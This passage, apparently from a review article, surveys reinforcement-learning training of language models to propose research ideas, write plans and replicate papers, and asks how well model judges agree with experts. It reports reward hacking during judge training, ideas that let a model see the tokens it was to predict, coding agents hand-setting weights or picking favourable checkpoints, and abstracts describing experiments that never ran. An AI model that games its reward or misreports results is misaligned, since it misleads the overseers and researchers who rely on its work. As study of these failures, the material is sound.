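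Such a vote can reward an idea for its likely citations, as one pair shows. The original paper had found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly amplifies what a model can already do. Before its own training, the generator proposed making the model's answers more varied before reinforcement learning begins. After training, it proposed a bonus during reinforcement learning for unlikely but promising answers. All three models chose the second idea. Gemini called it "better-branded", and GLM-5 argued that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward more readily than changes to earlier training. These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they don't show that the method would work. Both abstracts also report successful experiments that never took place, as CycleResearcher's papers did in 2024.

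The study's main limit is that language models judged the ideas from titles and abstracts, and nobody carried any of them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may therefore not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest implementing some of them in future work. They defend the vote by reporting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That supports using it to compare finished papers with very different citation counts, but two ideas that versions of the same model wrote about the same paper are much more alike, and neither has any results.

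The trained generator also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Rewards from later papers and other sources

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues used a more specific target in *GIANTS* (2026). Their model reads summaries of two earlier papers and tries to predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. For example, the summaries might describe deep neural networks and learning through self-play, which the later paper combines in the Go program AlphaGo. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the similarity between the predicted and real insights from 1 to 10, and this rating is the reward for GRPO.

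The training set had 10,335 papers, all on language and computation. The test set had 7,504 papers published after July 2023 in eight fields, including physics and quantitative biology. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the test and was also tested itself. The 4B starting model scored 4.75, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and it also did better than SFT on the real insights. On 60 predictions, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of two PhD students' ratings.

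This reward has an advantage over predicted citations because each target is an idea that researchers worked out. But it shares a weakness with rubrics drawn from a single paper, since a better idea that nobody published would score badly. The task also leaves out a difficult part of research, which is choosing which two papers to combine. Some of the later papers may have been in the starting model's training data, so part of the gain could come from learning to recall them.

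The citation-trained 30B judge, which was not used in this training, preferred the trained model's insights to the starting model's in 68% of pairs. People also found the trained model's insights clearer, so clarity may partly explain the judge's preference.

Other work trains models on different judgments of ideas. *Debate as Reward* (2026) derives the reward for an idea from a debate among several models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a judge to predict which of two ideas for the same goal will succeed. Training this judge with reinforcement learning alone consistently led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. The final method uses SFT on a small set of worked examples before reinforcement learning.

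### Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning

Automated reviewers are another possible source of reward. CycleReviewer, used in 2024, had learned only by SFT. In *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a 7B reviewer first searches for related papers and then learns to review by reinforcement learning. Part of its reward measures how close its rating ŝ is to the average human rating s:

closeness = exp( −(s − ŝ)² / 2σ² ),

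where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. If σ is 1, a rating that is one point off earns 0.61 and one that is two points off earns 0.14.

On its own, this reward produced generic reviews, because almost any text could earn it as long as the rating was close. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a penalty for missing sections and a second judge that compares each review with a reference review. They also found that without SFT first, the ratings collapsed to around 6. Many papers have average scores between 5 and 6, so a middling rating is usually a safe guess, but a reviewer that gives every idea a 6 would be useless as a reward model. To discourage this, they trained on fewer middling papers and more very good and very bad ones.

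A reviewer can also become less critical during training. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) rewarded an 8B reviewer for nine qualities of a review and for accurately using separate notes on a paper's figures and novelty. The score for criticism tended to fall when the scores for praise and for agreement with the novelty notes rose. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping such rewards in future work. A policy trained against a reviewer that has come to favour praise over criticism would have less incentive to fix its weak ideas. Both reviewers read full papers, so they would also need to be adapted to grade an idea from an abstract.

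### Keeping the ideas varied

The round-robin gives ideas no credit for being different, although someone who asks a model for ten ideas gains little from ten versions of the same one. Tong and colleagues list recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

Adding a bonus for variety helps less than one might expect. Suppose that two ideas have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and both get a bonus of 0.2 because they differ from each other. Their rewards become 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 before division by the standard deviation, exactly as it would without the bonus. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with K attempts per question, a bonus of this kind keeps only

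(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of its intended weight. That is nothing for two attempts, a third for four and three-sevenths for eight. Their remedy credits each answer with the change it makes to the average reward of the whole group.

They tested both methods on NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety in open-ended answers, with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. Standard GRPO lost its diversity in every run, while the corrected method kept it and produced more useful sets of answers. The test didn't involve research ideas, for which there is less evidence. In one experiment, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) added a diversity reward to a reward for how well the ideas worked. The average similarity between each round's ideas and the previous round's stayed steady, which suggests that the model kept exploring.

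### Learning one researcher's taste

A citation count combines the choices of a whole field, but researchers often disagree about what is worth doing. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to learn individual preferences from 15 comparisons per person. They didn't use reinforcement learning, and they kept the language model's weights fixed.

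Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and gives each criterion a weight. Suppose proposal A leads B by one point on novelty and trails by one point on generality. With weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.4 for generality, A scores 0.2 higher. A researcher who cares more about generality might have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which put B ahead by 0.4. The system starts with weights and rules for an average researcher and adjusts them to each person's choices. To improve the starting point, a teacher model uses later evidence, such as citations and follow-up work, to revise the scoring instructions. This is another use of privileged information, since the system itself is given only what was known when the proposal was written.

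Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each judged ten more pairs as a test. The score is the share of pairs predicted correctly in both orders, weighted by the researcher's confidence.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model prompted with the 15 comparisons | 0.479 |
| Average researcher, no personal adjustment | 0.680 |
| Full method with personal adjustment | 0.693 |
| Full method, starting from the citation-trained judge instead | 0.644 |

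Personal adjustment added only 0.013, or about one of the 70 test pairs. Almost all of the advantage over prompting came from the starting point. Fan and colleagues show two researchers making opposite choices on the same pairs, so individual taste exists, but 15 comparisons per person may be too few to learn much of it.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data and did use reinforcement learning. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Each set of ratings trained its own reward model, which then trained an 8B idea generator with GRPO. The reward is

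taste score − penalties for quality, format and length.

Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language to reduce the effect of persuasive wording on the score. A separate judge rates five qualities, including novelty and faithfulness to earlier work, from 0 to 4, and each point below 4 subtracts 0.25 from the reward. Ideas longer than 2,000 characters lose up to 2 points. An idea with a taste score of 4.6, a total of two points short of full marks from the judge, and a length of 3,000 characters would receive 4.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.1.

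The reward models also measure how much tastes differ. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas a PhD researcher had rated higher.

| Ratings to predict | Trained on the same researcher | Trained on the other PhD researcher | Trained on a language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

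The two people agreed with each other much more than with any of the language models. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The people gave one overall rating while the language models scored several qualities, and only the reward models trained on the language models' ratings received the literature review as input. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that language models' votes, like those in the citation study, reflect what researchers would choose to work on.

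Gu and colleagues also had each researcher compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One researcher preferred the personal generator's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other researcher did in 17 of 30. If there were no difference, a combined result at least this favorable to the personal generators would occur about 8% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models serving as judges, preferred the full method to a version without the taste score in 51 of 76 pairs, and to a version without the quality judge in 69. A model of someone's taste was evidently a poor reward without a separate check on quality. The full method also won 60 of 76 pairs against the best of eight ideas from the untrained generator, as chosen by the taste model. Training therefore did more than make the starting model's better ideas easier to find, although the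 selection didn't use the quality penalties.

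## 2026: rewards from experiments that agents run

In 2026, two projects based the reward on experiments that ran during training, which can show whether an idea works when predicted citations and a researcher's taste cannot. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, published in January, Si, Yang and colleagues trained an idea generator on measured results. For an idea meant to make a model better at mathematics, for example, the reward was the accuracy the model reached. In August, Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, the agent that replicates figures, on a judge's verdict about each whole experiment. A measured score leaves little room for opinion, but someone must choose one number that captures success. When no such number exists, a judge can still grade the experiment, though its verdict can be wrong.

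### Scoring an idea by running it

In Si and colleagues' system, one model proposes an idea in ordinary language and a coding model implements it. Given the idea and a working baseline program, the coding model writes ten candidate changes to the code. If a change can't be applied, the model gets the error log and up to two more tries. The system then runs the program with the first change that applies successfully and reports its score. If the code fails to run, the idea scores zero. Reinforcement learning updates only the model that proposes ideas.

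The first research task was to improve the pre-training of a small language model on web text. Each idea got 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error. The second was to improve on GRPO as a post-training method for teaching mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was the model's best accuracy on a fixed set of problems within a time limit.

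During early development, several ideas changed the model so that it could read the tokens it was supposed to predict, which made even a measured score unreliable. Si and colleagues therefore kept the evaluation settings fixed and had the model produce one token at a time in the final test.

The score also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the post-training task, 84% of them ran, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 wrote the code. A low score also doesn't prove that an idea is bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding varied answers, an idea that Si and colleagues describe as highly similar to a recently published method. It reached 19.2% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. It is unclear from the score whether the method was unsuited to the task or poorly implemented.

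### Better averages without better discoveries

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, using groups of 256 ideas for post-training and 128 for pre-training.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, post-training task | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Average reward, pre-training task | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Pre-training ideas that used one of two common changes | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

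The average score rose on both tasks, but the best score in each round showed no clear trend. Even at the end, the average idea on the post-training task scored below the 48.0% baseline, partly because failures counted as zero. On the pre-training task, the model had converged on replacing one type of normalisation layer with another or averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Its reasoning also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, so Si and colleagues suspect that training favoured short reasoning because it led to simpler ideas.

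The pre-training reward probably made this worse. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gets a reward of 0.307, and the lowest loss in the study, 3.141, gets only 0.318. Suppose that 63% of the ideas in a group run and match the baseline, while the rest fail and get no reward. The average reward is then about 0.194, as it was at the start of training. GRPO would give an idea that changes nothing an advantage of +0.77, the best idea in the study +0.84, and a failure −1.31. The policy would learn to avoid failures, but training would barely favor the best idea over one that changes nothing. By the same calculation, the whole increase to 0.246 would be explained if 80% of ideas ran instead of 63%. This estimate is rough because some ideas ran but did worse than the baseline.

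The choice of formula can't fully explain this, because accuracy separates good ideas from mediocre ones much better, yet the best post-training score didn't improve either. Si and colleagues tried three remedies on that task: showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer outputs, and penalising ideas similar to the previous round's. None brought a clear gain in the early rounds, so the researchers stopped the runs. Rewarding length kept the reasoning long, but the total reward no longer rose. The similarity penalty kept the ideas varied without making them markedly better.

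Evolutionary search worked much better. It puts the results of earlier ideas into the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. At first, half of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the baseline, and the other half are something different. The share of combinations then grows. The table shows the best results after ten rounds.

| Task | Baseline | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
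|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to a target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course's leaderboard for post-training and a public leaderboard for pre-training. On post-training, search and the best student are practically tied. The winning idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dropped GRPO's clipping and reweighting and then tuned the settings. The simplified method resembles REINFORCE, which had also done slightly better than GRPO in the search-agent experiments by Xu and colleagues. Si and colleagues classify the winning idea as tuning, meaning that search found an effective combination of options the baseline program already offered.

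Search also needed far fewer ideas. Each search tried 500 for post-training or 800 for pre-training, while the reinforcement learning runs tried about 10,200 and 8,700. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than the model that Si and colleagues trained. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

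Search needs to find only one excellent idea and can ignore the failures, whereas standard GRPO raises the average reward. In a summary for the ICML conference, Si and colleagues write that the trained models "converge on safe, simple ideas". They caution that they did not test whether the best ideas work at larger scales or on other data.

### Faraday and the missing figures

Most experiments don't aim to maximize a single number. A replication, for example, succeeds if it tests the original claim properly, even when its numbers differ from those in the paper. Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks from 100 well-known papers, to train an agent called Faraday on such work. They work at Inherent, a start-up whose founding team came from DeepMind, Microsoft and Reka AI. According to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026), the company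 is building a platform, also called Faraday, to work out which scientific questions are worth asking.

To make a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a results figure in a paper and software removes it. Falck and colleagues checked every task by hand. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access, one hour, and one-seventh of an H200 data-centre GPU. It has to rebuild the experiment, draw the figure and write up what it did. It may not download the original paper or use existing code for it. If the full experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

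Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that plans the work and delegates the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and on GPT-5.5 for the final stages and the evaluation. Falck and colleagues estimate that the model behind Codex is at least a hundred times larger than Faraday. Under its instructions, Faraday must not write code itself and must give Codex many small jobs instead of one large one.

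In one task, the agent had to train a neural network to produce a precisely timed signal. After the first attempt failed, Codex began setting the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a training method that worked. On the same task without Faraday, GPT-5.5 steered the network towards the expected signal and then picked a favourable checkpoint.

### A judge that can rerun the code

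Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so the rubric concerns the paper's claims and not details such as the range of an axis. The policy never sees the rubric, although its instructions explain in general terms what makes a good replication. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions:

1. **Visual match.** The new figure resembles the original.
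2. **Claim.** The results support the paper's scientific claim.
3. **Implementation.** The experiment tests what the paper describes.
4. **Effort.** The agent makes good use of its computing budget.
5. **Integrity.** The agent follows the rules and doesn't cheat.

One paper studies how a language model learns facts about invented people and then forgets them when it learns about new ones. The implementation score is 0 if the agent trains a public model on unrelated text. It is 0.5 if the agent sets up the two groups of people but measures the model's errors on both together, which hides the forgetting. The agent can get full marks with a smaller model than the paper's, but it must measure the errors for each group separately.

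The reward is the average of the five scores, so visual match counts as much as implementation.

This judge has much more evidence than an automated reviewer that sees only a finished paper. It gets the original figure, the agent's code and its history, and a record of everything the agent did. It can also rerun the code on the same hardware, but it has ten minutes, so it can repeat only part of an experiment that took an hour.

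Training used 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and ran for 659 steps, with eight attempts at each of ten tasks per step. Falck and colleagues used a modified GRPO and, in the later stages, weighted individual turns by their estimated importance. Attempts lasted up to 30 minutes at first and up to an hour later, so the experiments took at most about 5,300 GPU-hours, not counting the judge or the language models. The pre-training ideas in Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning run could have used up to 29,000 GPU-hours. Small replications therefore provide rewards with fairly little compute, though the coding agent and the judge add to the total.

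### Results against larger models

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its own company's coding software. All three agents had the same time and hardware for the main tests and made eight attempts at each task.

| Test | Compared with | Result for Faraday |
|---|---|---|
| 242 training tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Beat both on 73% |
| 68 held-out tasks from AI-for-science papers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Beat both on 60% |
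| 20 modified tasks | GPT-5.5 | Ahead on 19 |
| 8 tasks with more time and computing power | Claude Opus 4.8 | Ahead on 5 |

The held-out result is the more meaningful of the first two. The 73% comes from tasks that Faraday had trained on, going through the whole set about 27 times. The held-out papers cover subjects that were absent from training, such as weather forecasting and materials science. If the three agents were equally good, Faraday would beat both others on about a third of the tasks, so 60% is a clear lead on the judge's scores. But the average margin was small, at 6% over Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% over GPT-5.5.

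Reinforcement learning clearly made a difference. Before training, the same Qwen model was the weakest agent in the comparison, even though it had the same tools, including the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. Access to Codex also helped during training. A version of the model trained to do its own programming scored lower at the same number of steps, despite having twice as long per attempt, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

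Falck and colleagues then tested whether better instructions could give GPT-5.5 the same advantage. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt after reading its attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt included warnings against substituting a simpler method, choosing favourable results and submitting with more than 40 minutes unused, but it produced no meaningful improvement. Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't appear able to match the gain from training, but they searched for a prompt only once. The search used 1,920 attempts, compared with about 53,000 in Faraday's training, and started from the weaker of the two commercial agents. Another useful test would be to have Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 direct Codex in Faraday's place.

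### Changed claims and larger experiments

In their announcement, Falck and colleagues hope that replication will prepare agents for original research, as it did Michael Faraday, who invented the electric motor while repeating other people's experiments for a review. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write two variants of a task from each of ten papers. One kept the paper's claim but changed the dataset or environment, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually reversing it. The paper's text, caption and figure were changed to match.

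In one of the ten papers, by Si and colleagues, the original figure shows that models can turn most of their ideas into working code and that the best idea beats the baseline. In the reversed version of the figure, few ideas become working code and none beats the baseline.

Faraday's lead on 19 of the 20 variants is hard to interpret because the reversed claims contradict published findings. If the original finding is sound, a careful replication should usually fail to support the reversed one. The judge may give a high score to an agent that reports this conflict honestly, but it may also reward one that distorts the experiment to support the false claim. The ten variants with new datasets are a better test of whether the skill transfers. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday innovates better than GPT-5.5 only "in a weak sense" and caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks.

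The test with more computing power gave each agent one attempt at each of eight tasks, with up to eight hours and eight B300 GPUs. Faraday had the higher average and won five tasks. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five tasks 36% of the time, so the result mainly shows that Faraday can still work at this scale. Falck and colleagues say a stronger claim would require more tasks and a check of the judge on larger experiments.

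### The judge and the human raters

The same kind of judge supplied the reward and scored the evaluation, so the table has no scores from a held-out judge. Faraday is unlikely to have just memorised what to do, because the evaluation used new papers and new rubrics, but it may have learned which features of a replication GPT-5.5 scores highly. The other agents had no such training. The prompt experiment partly answers this objection, because the rewritten prompt drew on the judge's comments and still didn't help. However, 53,000 scored attempts can teach an agent scoring patterns that are hard to put into a prompt.

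On the training tasks, Faraday's advantage over the commercial agents came mostly from effort, support for the claim and visual match. On implementation and integrity, the dimensions closest to rigour, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. Falck and colleagues describe Faraday as more rigorous than the commercial agents, but the examples in which it trains a network properly and a competitor takes a shortcut come from the tasks with the largest gaps in score, so they don't show how the agents usually behave.

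Human raters provide independent evidence, but only about attempts where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both commercial agents. Eleven people with completed or ongoing PhDs made 41 blind rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday with one by each competitor. They ranked Faraday first in 29. Random ranking would put it first in about 14, so chance is unlikely to explain their preference.

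The study therefore shows that people often agree with the judge when it scores Faraday much higher than the other agents, though even then the raters didn't put Faraday first in 12 of the 41 rankings. The study can't show how often people would agree when the judge scores Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 highest. They would probably agree with the judge less often on a typical task, where the gap in scores is smaller. A separate study of disputed attempts found only weak agreement between the judge and human rankings. Falck and colleagues say that their design allows no conclusion about which agent people prefer on average, and they call for a larger study on randomly selected tasks.

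They also asked the original researchers to comment on four of the replications. The researchers praised a "nice and clever toy task design" and the way one implementation followed an equation in the paper, but found one problem "probably too easy", part of a write-up poor, and some of the code needlessly convoluted. They know the experiments well, but four replications are too few to show how good Faraday is overall.

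Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year. Some of those papers will contain results that don't replicate. Choosing well-known papers has mostly avoided this problem so far. An agent that honestly fails to reproduce a false result should earn a higher reward than one that forces the expected curve. That requires a judge that can tell a false result from a failed attempt to reproduce a true one, and Falck and colleagues don't yet trust Faraday's failures as evidence against a paper.

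## How far judges agree with experts and with executed results

Most of the reported gains in research plans, ideas and reports depend on a language model's judgments. Assessing those gains requires knowing how often these judgments match expert opinion, and how often experts are right about work that nobody has done yet.

Researchers have used two statistics to measure agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1.

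| Comparison | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models and experts, on research plans | kappa | 0.297 |
| Rubric judge and a human, on replications | tau | 0.19 |
| Plain judge and a human, on replications | tau | 0.15 |
| Two humans, on replications | tau | 0.30 |
| Two draws of the rubric judge | tau | 0.66 |
| Two draws of the plain judge | tau | 0.46 |

### Research plans

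Goel and colleagues found a kappa of 0.297 between the majority verdict of their three-model jury and the consensus of their machine-learning experts. If the jury and the experts each preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals, they would agree on 58% of goals by chance, and this kappa would mean that they actually agreed on about 70%. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would also agree with the experts on 70% of goals, but its kappa would be zero.

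For this comparison, the jury followed the instructions written for the experts. The gains on medical papers and preprints were measured with rubric scores instead, so the kappa is little evidence of how reliable those gains are.

The experts graded machine-learning plans against the rubrics far more leniently than the jury of models did. They marked 73.8% of the criteria as satisfied for the starting model and 79.8% for the trained one, while the jury, grading plans for a larger set of goals, marked 25.6% and 31.4%. Both show a gain of about six points, though the match may be partly luck, since each of the experts' figures has a margin of error of nearly three points. Still, judges can agree on how much the plans improved even when they differ widely on how good the plans are.

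### Replications

Falck and colleagues compared the rubric judge that graded Faraday's replications with a plain judge. The plain judge used the same model with one general prompt for every task, similar to the instructions for human raters. Nineteen people with completed or ongoing PhDs produced 76 rankings of attempts at ten tasks, with six attempts per task.

A tau of 0.19 means that the rubric judge and a human put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two humans agreed on 65%. These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed. When the judges order a pair in opposite ways, one of them must disagree with the human. Such tasks are useful for finding out which judge is closer to human opinion. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, but this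 is inconclusive because a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

The paper's abstract says the rubric judge "agrees with human assessment of replication quality", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Disagreement among the humans limits how well any judge could do. If each person's ranking combines a shared opinion with independent, normally distributed noise, a judge that knew the shared opinion perfectly would reach a tau of only about 0.47 with a single person, but the rubric judge is well below even that.

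The judge is also much more consistent with itself (0.66) than with people. Much of its disagreement with them must therefore be systematic, and repeating the evaluation won't reduce that part.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging does help with the random part. Let n be the noise variance of one verdict divided by the variance of the real differences between attempts. With m verdicts per attempt, the share of the variation in scores that comes from noise is

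n / (n + m).

If noise accounts for half of the variation in scores from a single verdict, averaging three verdicts cuts its share to a quarter, and averaging eight cuts it to a ninth. Falck and colleagues measured this share on 16 groups of eight attempts from Faraday's training, scoring every attempt eight times with each judge. The plain judge needed eight verdicts to get the share as low as the rubric judge did with three. This implies that a single verdict from the plain judge was about 2.7 times as noisy, relative to the real differences between attempts. The noise matters because GRPO can turn a small random difference in scores into a large update.

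Noise also averages out over tasks. Suppose that a trained model really does write the better plan for 70% of goals, and that a judge picks the better plan only 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will prefer the trained model for

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of goals. With 100 goals the standard error is five points, so 54% would be indistinguishable from no improvement. With the 1,496 preprint goals in the test set of Goel and colleagues, the standard error is 1.3 points and the improvement is clear. A judge that is nearly useless on any one plan can thus detect an average gain, although it makes the gain look smaller than it is.

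The conclusion depends on the condition "whichever model wrote it". If training has made the plans more elaborate but no better, and the judge favors elaborate plans enough to choose them 54% of the time, the result is the same 54%, and testing on more goals only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Something similar happened with efficiency in the planning study. The training grader reported an improvement that neither Claude nor the experts found, and more verdicts from that grader would not have exposed the problem.

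A jury of different models removes a bias only if its members don't share it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, language models' paper reviews focus heavily on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

All of this treats expert opinion as the standard, but experts who rate a proposal are guessing too. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such guesses by having people do the research. (Chenglei Si later led the project that used measured results as the reward for ideas.)

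Forty-three researchers each carried out an idea from an earlier study, in which experts had rated proposals without knowing who wrote them. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All of them proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factuality and safety. The researchers chose the topics they preferred, and each received a random idea from one of those topics. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

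| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, they scored lower on all four. The evidence is solid that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but it is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. The final difference is significant on most measures if each review counts as a separate observation, but not if each idea does. Counting by idea is the right method for this question, because several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general.

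Much of the drop seems to come from reviewers often assuming that a proposed method would work, then noticing small improvements, missing baselines and high computing costs once they saw the results. Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could finish in three months. Reviewers were impressed by one idea's plan to study native speakers from different cultures, but the researcher who carried out the project used a language-model judge instead. Researchers replaced human evaluations this way in six AI ideas and no human-written ones, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

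People working on human ideas spent longer on them, 113 hours compared with 94, which could explain a little of the difference. But reviewers rated both groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to be the main cause.

Ratings made before execution poorly predicted those made after it, which is the more worrying finding for anyone training an idea generator. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32. With only 24 ideas, even that is compatible with no relationship, so early ratings could still have some value, but the study gives no sign that they have much. A judge that matched the experts perfectly on unexecuted ideas could therefore still reward the wrong ones.

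The study covers only prompting methods, and its ideas came from a 2024 model not specifically trained to propose research. Ideas from newer or trained models might hold up better. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past experiments, which would at least train them to predict experimental results.

### Agents' papers, graded by people who had studied the question

A finished paper gives a judge more to go on than a proposal, but conference reviewers are still an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore relied on the judgment of researchers who had already spent months on the same question.

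An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The first was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its earlier data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers by conference standards. They gave the first paper a 2 out of 6 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

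The agent handled the engineering without help, and the reviewers found its first hypotheses reasonable. It then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

The agent also had its drafts reviewed by a copy of itself that saw only the finished PDF. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the experts later named. In the second project, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics couldn't prove that no useful signal existed, which was also the human reviewer's main complaint. But it buried the serious faults among minor ones, and it mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave an outright rejection. The agent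 responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

Kirgis and colleagues see a generator–verifier gap, since the model could criticise a paper better than it could write one. A reliable reviewer would make a valuable reward. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. Correct rejections wouldn't be enough for GRPO, which learns by comparing outputs, and the study doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell which of two bad papers is slightly better.

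Two questions are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own favoured approaches, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The scores should therefore not be treated as precise, but the specific faults the reviewers found are hard to attribute to bias, especially as the AI reviewer also found many of them.

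### Who judged each gain

The table lists the main gains from training on open-ended research tasks and the evidence for each. It leaves out search agents trained on short questions, whose gains are measured against stored answers.

| Gain from training | Experts | Other models | Executed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning plans by Goel and colleagues | 25 experts, 100 goals, 70% preference | Three-model jury | None |
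| Medical and preprint plans by Goel and colleagues | None | Three-model jury | None |
| PaperGym's plans | None | Model judges | None |
| CycleResearcher's papers | Three experts read ten papers, without testing the effect of training | The reviewer that supplied the reward | None, since the papers' results were invented |
| LDC's ideas | 15 experts, ideas from 30 papers | Not needed for the main result | None |
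| Ideas trained on predicted citations | None | Votes by three models | None |
| TIGER's personal idea generators | Two researchers, 60 comparisons with GPT-4.1 | Three model judges | None |
| DR Tulu's reports | Wrote some of the grading criteria | Benchmark judges | Not applicable |
| Faraday's replications | 41 rankings of attempts that the judge already favoured | Rubric judge, also used in training | Agents ran the experiments, but the judge scored them |
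| Ideas trained on measured results | None | Not needed | Average score rose, best score showed no clear trend |

Experts have confirmed gains in plans and ideas, but only in machine learning and related fields, and they judged the work without seeing any results. Only one gain is based entirely on measured results, and much of it may come from fewer failed runs.

The missing experiment is to carry out plans that a model wrote before and after training, and compare the results. Si and colleagues' design would suit this well. At the rates they paid, 43 projects and 181 reviews come to about $123,000, not counting computing costs. That is far too expensive for a reward that must be computed thousands of times during training, but a large company could easily afford it once, as a final test.

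## How agents exploit the judges that reward them

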